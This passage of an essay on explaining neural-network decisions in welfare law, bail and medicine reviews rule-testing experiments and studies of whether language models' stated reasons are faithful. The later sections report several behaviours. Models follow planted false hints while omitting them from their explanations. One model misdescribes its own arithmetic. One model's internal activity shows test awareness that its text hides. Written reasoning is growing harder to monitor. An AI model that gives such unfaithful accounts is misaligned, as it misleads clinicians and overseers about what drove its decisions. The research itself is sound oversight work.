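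But a user can't see why the network treats two images as similar. A radiologist shown a scan beside a prototype tumour might assume they match in shape, when the network compares them mostly by brightness. Li and colleagues tested their network on images of digits, cars and clothing, not patients, and acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the problem of accountability.

Lawyers would find this kind of explanation familiar because they often argue that a precedent differs from their client's case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) mentions a proposal to run a separate case-based system alongside a predictive model to supply the explanation. The system's precedents might persuade a court even if they had no effect on the model's prediction. A prototype used in the calculation avoids this problem, but Eric Loomis could still have objected that resembling past reoffenders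 did not mean he would reoffend.

### Six rules for a welfare benefit

All three comparisons are of limited use if the network has not learned what an expert in its position would know. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, found a way to check. His *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993) used an imaginary welfare benefit, so that he knew the correct reason for every decision. The benefit helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

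- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five years' contributions
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in savings
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient was an out-patient

A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the claimants qualified. The program divided the other half into six equal groups, made each group fail a different condition, and filled in their remaining facts at random. Bench-Capon trained three networks of different depths on these cases. On 2,000 new cases generated the same way, the networks were between 98.75% and 99.25% accurate.

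He then created claimants who met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied their ages from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved almost everyone, including children. The third gave age some weight, but approved people who were far too young and treated men and women as if their pension ages were 15 years apart instead of 5. All three ignored the condition on distance.

The networks could still score about 99% because most unqualified claimants failed several conditions at once. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would correctly refuse the 800 unqualified claimants designed to fail one of those four. The other 400 were designed to fail a condition it ignores, but if each of them also had an even chance of failing each of the four it applies, only one in sixteen would get through, giving 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases.

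An invented claimant is 40, has £5,000 in savings and meets the other four conditions. A network that checks savings but ignores age correctly refuses him. A faithful explanation of the refusal would mention his savings, and nobody would see anything wrong. He then spends £2,500 on a new roof and applies again. He is still 25 years too young, but the network approves him. Its first decision was correct only because he happened to fail a condition that it had learned.

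Bench-Capon exposed the problem by testing the networks on cases in which every unqualified claimant failed exactly one condition. Their scores fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied only four of the conditions, but applied them perfectly, would have scored 83%, so these networks must have been applying some of those four badly too. Real claims might well look more like this test, since people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply. A benefits office that bought the network for its 99% accuracy could find it wrong in about a quarter of cases.

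### More data or better-chosen data

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added larger training sets. They also trained networks on near misses, where every unqualified claimant failed only one condition. The table gives approximate average accuracy over 50 runs. In the last two columns, only the named facts decide whether a claimant qualifies.

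| Training data | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age and sex | Distance and type of patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 2,400 cases with near misses | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 cases with near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

Refusing everybody would have scored 57.5% on the age test, so even the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases had learned little about pension ages. Near misses helped far more than extra data. With 2,400 cases, the networks that had learned the age condition better did slightly worse on the ordinary test, so a buyer who compared only ordinary accuracy would have chosen the network that ignored age.

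When Steging and colleagues removed everything except the conditions on age and distance, the networks learned both almost perfectly, which shows that these conditions were not too hard to learn. With all six conditions and ordinary training data, the networks could get nearly every answer right without learning those two, so nothing in training forced them to.

The next experiment used real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they cause. The version used has five conditions. There must be damage, the person's act must have caused it, and the act must be unlawful. The act must also be imputable to the person, through fault, a legal rule or common opinion. If the act broke a statutory duty, that duty must have been meant to prevent this kind of damage. Ten yes-or-no facts determine whether the conditions are met, which gives 1,024 possible cases.

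Networks trained on every possible case were almost perfect. Those trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. On 128 cases in which only imputability was in doubt, they scored 91% to 94%. This is only slightly better than the 87.5% a network would have scored by always answering yes, since the act was imputable in 112 of those cases. Steging and colleagues write that the networks wrongly held people liable in 87.5% of the other 16 cases, but their own accuracy figures imply an error rate of roughly 50% to 70%, which is still high.

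Post-hoc explanations might not have revealed the fault. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each fact affected an output. In a 2022 talk, *Responsible AI*, Steging reported that 11 of the 12 relevant facts had a high impact in a network that had learned the welfare rules badly. The exception was the claimant's sex, and an inspector could easily excuse its low impact because sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. High accuracy and the right list of facts would have wrongly suggested sound reasoning, because a network can give age a lot of weight and still apply the wrong age limit.

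Steging and colleagues instead recommend asking experts to write test cases in which a single rule decides the answer, much as programmers test one part of a program at a time. This works only where somebody knows the rule. A benefits office could write such cases from the statute, and a hospital could check that a model does not diagnose pneumonia merely because a patient is over 80. A bail court could not use the method to check predictions of rearrest, because it has no rule for who will be rearrested. The method is also largely untested on real records, since both experiments used small networks and artificial data.

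The same researchers later tested language models with puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025), they report that the models available in January 2025 often failed even simple versions. Newer models have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The test's design is still instructive for anyone buying a model, because the correct answer to the more complicated puzzles was "no" about 91% of the time, and a model could have scored that well by always answering "no".

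### Do we ask more of networks than of people?

People also get things right without knowing why. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect decision makers to explain their decisions accurately. In anchoring experiments, people first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 estimate a much higher price than people asked about $30,000. Yet they confidently deny that the number influenced them. Judge Horne's assurance about the COMPAS scores could be mistaken in the same way.

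If doctors and judges sometimes make up their reasons after deciding, it may be a double standard to reject a network because it cannot give its real reasons. By this argument, we should assess experts and networks alike by their results, so a patient who accepts a radiologist's hunch because the radiologist is usually right should also accept the output of a network that is usually right.

One difference is that human experts share their training. A second radiologist has learned to read the same signs as the first, so she can look where he pointed and assume he knows things he never mentions. Colleagues would likewise assume that an experienced benefits officer knows children do not draw pensions. Two of Bench-Capon's networks had not learned this, and their accuracy did not reveal the gap.

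Experts can also answer questions, even about knowledge they cannot at first describe. The neonatal nurses initially could not say how they spotted infections. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became a training programme.

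A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. An officer who refuses a man because he is 40 commits herself to refusing the next 40-year-old, and a tribunal can hold her to that. An appeal court can hold a judge to her reasons in the same way. But a heat map or a list of influential facts sets no rule that a network must follow in the next case.

A doctor who gives false or careless reasons can lose her licence, whereas any penalty for a neural network's errors has to fall on its maker or user. This contrast is weaker for judges, who are immune from damages and seldom face discipline. Sanctions do not always improve decisions either, because they can encourage defensive practice.

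A network is easier to examine than a person in one respect. Bench-Capon could change a claimant's age, keep everything else the same and rerun the case as often as he liked. Nobody can do that with a judge, who would remember the earlier version and might decide the same case differently on another day. Proponents of the double-standard argument are right that human reasons are often unreliable, but that is a better reason to test networks in ways we cannot test people than to demand less of them. Such testing is particularly important because a fault in one network can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist's recurring mistake affects only her own patients.

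Wei and colleagues' "AI Colleague" would have to withstand the kind of questioning the nurses faced. A language model can already answer questions about its reasons in ordinary words, but its answers will help a doctor find a mistake only if they accurately describe how it produced the output.

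## Whether a medical model's stated reasons are its real ones

To check whether a language model describes its own workings accurately, researchers need independent evidence of those workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". Its second choice was protein in the urine.

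A model answered a medical question with "visual disturbances", a symptom of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The question did not name preeclampsia, but the model did when it justified its answer afterwards. It might have identified the disease first and then chosen one of its symptoms. Or it might have learned that passages like this one tend to end with "visual disturbances", and added the diagnosis later because it sounded right. The answer and justification would read the same in either case.

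### Tracing one answer through the network

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognisable concept. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly. Some of the features active in the pregnant woman's case responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia".

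They then calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which the points are features and the arrows are their effects on one another. After the researchers had removed weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, the graph had four main parts:

1. The description of the patient activated features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, abdominal pain and her other signs.
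2. Together these activated the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the rest contributed much less.
3. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival explanation for the pain, became active at the same time.
4. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two that the model ranked highest.

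The graph describes the imitation, which does not match the original model exactly, so the researchers also tested the original by suppressing its preeclampsia features and running the case again. The features for the disease's symptoms became inactive, and the model's first choice of symptom to ask about changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease, the rival diagnosis. A model that was only completing a familiar passage would not be expected to switch to such a sensible question. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the result as evidence of something like understanding, because the links between the features mirror the links between the disease and its symptoms.

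In this case, the model's stated reason was a real one, at least in outline. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even those graphs capture a small fraction of the computation. The method does not explain how the model moves information between words, and it cannot interpret the differences between the imitation and the original. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas a hospital patient's record may run to many thousands.

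The preeclampsia case was also a textbook one. In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and ankles that swelled by evening, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This question helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The graph showed why the heart failure features were active, but the features for acute coronary syndrome had only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

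Anthropic also found that the same model misdescribed its own method. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the approximate sum along one path and computed the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. A model trained on many medical textbooks could likewise give the textbook reasoning for a diagnosis it had reached in some other way, much as human experts can supply reasons after the fact.

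### Removing the evidence a model cites

Doctors and most researchers cannot see inside commercial models, but they can change a question and check whether the answer changes as the stated reasons imply. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Newer models have since replaced all three.

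In the first experiment, each model answered a question in up to five steps and supported every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Removing a quotation changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time. They concluded that the stated steps often had little to do with how the models reached their answers.

One of the researchers' examples shows why that conclusion is too strong. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. He has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells as its reasons. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that bacterial infections had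 put the boy in hospital several times. Even without that sentence, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis from the silver hair and the blood cells. That would not mean she had invented her reasons if she also cited the infections when she knew about them.

Removing one finding at a time cannot show whether the model ignored that finding or whether other findings backed it up. Afolabi and colleagues accept that this makes their method's result a lower bound. A better test would remove all the cited findings together and leave the uncited ones in place. If the model still gave the same answer, there would be strong reason to doubt its explanation.

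The paper also reports that removing evidence improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT originally answered 92 of every 100 questions correctly. Removals spoiled 5% of its right answers and corrected 31% of its wrong ones, so an average removal spoiled about 4.6 answers in every 100 questions and corrected about 2.5. Accuracy fell in all three models, so their answers depended partly on the cited evidence. It fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and, according to the paper's appendix, from 86% to 78% for Claude. The main text puts Claude's fall at one percentage point, but the other figures fit the appendix.

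Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models, including GPT-4o-mini, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's medical model MedGemma. Each model answered 150 exam questions and named five clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers deleted mentions of one concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. On average, 23.3% of the concepts counted as causal, from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for DeepSeek.

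The paper's worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother had been exposed to lithium. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding, based on a suspected diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features or the mother's history did not. The paper also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal, for a score of three out of five, but these are the model's conclusions and neither term appears in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

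Cited concepts passed the test less often when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that an easy question often contains several findings that point to the same answer, so deleting one changes nothing, while on a hard question the model is undecided and almost any edit can change its answer.

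Chance could have the same effect. Suppose a model gives one answer to a hard question 70% of the time and another answer 30% of the time. If someone asks it the same question twice, the answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). For an easy question with a 95% to 5% split, they will differ only 9.5% of the time. If the models' answers varied randomly in this test, as they did in the paper's repeated runs, part of the score is noise, which the scoring formula does not subtract. When the researchers reworded the newborn's case three times, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer once.

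Bolla and colleagues also warn hospitals against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. But repeated answers from a single model shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, so the 9% overlap is not evidence that different models reason differently. The overlap may be low partly because the same idea was worded differently. A doctor who asks the same model twice may still get one diagnosis with two sets of reasons, and cannot tell which set to believe.

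### Planting an answer

In their second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues looked for a weakness that earlier researchers had found in older models. The prompt contained three sample questions whose right answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different right answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so the pattern had hardly any influence for their explanations to disclose.

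The third experiment gave much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. The researchers added a line that named one option as correct, and in one version the line was false. The models had to explain their answers in two to four sentences.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a false hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
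| Chose the falsely hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the false hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

This test avoids the redundancy that weakens the deletion tests. The models would usually have answered correctly without the hint, so the hint changed the answer, yet two of the three models gave medical reasons that left it out. The researchers searched for mentions with a list of phrases, so they may have missed a subtle one. Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models, but it followed the false hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it.

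A doctor could give a model a hint without meaning to. If she asks about a patient's abdominal pain and adds that it is probably gallstones, the model may diagnose gallstones with a persuasive justification, and she may mistake this for a second opinion. A suspicion is a weaker cue than a statement that an option is correct, so the effect would probably be smaller than in the table. She can avoid it without losing anything by asking first and giving her own view afterwards, if at all.

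She is unlikely to spot the problem from the explanation alone. In a fourth experiment, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, including accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. When physicians found ChatGPT's replies more accurate and complete, laypeople tended to find them harder to understand. None of the raters could see what had caused a reply, so even the physicians were judging only whether it was sound, and a sound reply can still misrepresent how the model produced it.

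All this evidence comes from a small field. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the available tests up to October 2026 and found that faithfulness was the least developed part. They found only one clinical study that tested whether evidence mattered by removing it, and that study used multiple-choice questions. Real records contain contradictory notes, outdated diagnoses and other doctors' opinions, any of which could act as a hint.

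### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text cannot count as an explanation unless someone has checked it. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
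- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the reasoning and not from something else, such as a planted hint.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning leaves out no critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The last of the four conditions, soundness, does not belong with the others. If a model reasons badly, a faithful account would report that bad reasoning, and an injured patient's lawyer would want to see it. Barez and colleagues admit that soundness is not strictly required, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary.

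In hint experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. GPT-4o was also used to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and was 3 of 13 in law and finance. These are rough estimates, since GPT-4o worked from excerpts, but they suggest that developers of medical tools often assume a model's written reasoning is faithful, which the hint experiments put in doubt.

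Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any explanation of a few sentences must leave most of them out. They tested three small models on general-knowledge questions and first confirmed the usual result that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. In one of their other tests on the same cases, they replaced the whole chain of reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

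Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models for many explanations instead of one. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion. They take this as a sign that the model had been leaving the hint out for brevity. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in marks beside the answers, extra attempts hardly helped, which looks more like true unfaithfulness.

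The 90% figure is less reassuring for a doctor, who normally reads one explanation. If a model mentions a hint in 13% of its explanations, the chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A doctor who reads only the first explanation will see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their best argument is that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. A model told that the answer is gallstones might write at length about the pain under the ribs and barely mention the blood pressure, and this lopsided account might then lead it to answer gallstones. Each written step would then have helped cause the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind by measuring how much of a hint's influence passed through the text.

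Both sides accept that an explanation may leave things out. They disagree mainly about which omissions matter, and that depends on the reader. An engineer monitoring a model for misbehaviour can learn a lot from reasoning that only partly determines the model's answer. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know about anything that would have changed it, which in these experiments was the hint. A defendant has an even stronger claim to know. If a model drafted reasons for detaining him but actually relied on a prosecutor's remark in the file, he would spend the hearing disputing the wrong point. For decisions about patients and defendants, Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument, though Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation worthless.

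### A record made at each step

One way around the problem is to record the model's decisions as it makes them instead of asking it to explain them. Bao, Wu and colleagues built Decision2Care, a system for emergency care that writes no reasoning (*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, 2026). At each step, a model gives a probability for every option, such as which test to order or which disease the patient has. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as ordering a blood test if its probability reaches 0.5. The system logs the question, the information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule.

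The researchers ran Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions at a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It was right in 86.5% of cases and took about two seconds for each. Agents built on language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7% and took more than 90 seconds per case. Decision2Care did much worse on some diseases, including pneumonia, where it was right less than half the time.

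In one case, a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgeons had removed the gallbladder. From the history alone, the system gave an 89% probability to inflammation of the missing gallbladder and 5% to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot was 45% after an abdominal CT scan and 96% after a chest CT scan. The final diagnosis was correct, but it didn't show how wrong the system had been at the start. A hospital reviewing a case with a worse outcome could find the step at which the system dropped the right diagnosis, and whether the doctor had the decisive result by then.

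Because the system is fast, a reviewer can also remove a result and run the case again. When the researchers withheld two enzyme tests, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while withholding their scans or routine blood tests made no difference. In four cases the system gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and the researchers traced each mistake to a single imaging report. An expert witness could use this sort of evidence because it identifies what changed the decision without relying on the model's stated reasons.

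But the log has gaps. It shows that the chest scan report raised the probability of a clot but not what in the model made it respond that way, so the model is still opaque. The running list of possible diseases also comes from a separate question that does not affect what the system does next. By the end of the work-up, the true disease was at the top of that list in 93.3% of runs, but the final coded diagnosis was right in only 86.5%, so in some runs the list and the decision did not match. The system also worked from old records, where it could retrieve only tests that doctors had ordered. The researchers call for trials on new patients.

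Courts have less need for this kind of record with their risk scores, because a printout of the points would already accurately show how most of those scores were calculated. A judge would do better to read the points than to rely on a vendor's chatbot to explain the score in plain language.

### Translating internal activity into words

Researchers have also built tools that read a model's internal activity more directly than attribution graphs do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards them when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. In the pregnant woman's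 case, a description that mentioned preeclampsia should allow a closer match than one that mentioned only a headache.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, though its text did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help recover most of the numbers and still contain a false detail, and a doctor reading it could not tell which detail was false.

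Such tools are increasingly needed because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

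A hospital could not use these translation tools on most commercial models, because they require access to the model's internal numbers, which the maker does not share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for some open models that a hospital could run itself. In a lawsuit over a closed model, the patient's expert would need a court order for access, or would have to rely on a translation produced by the company the patient was suing.
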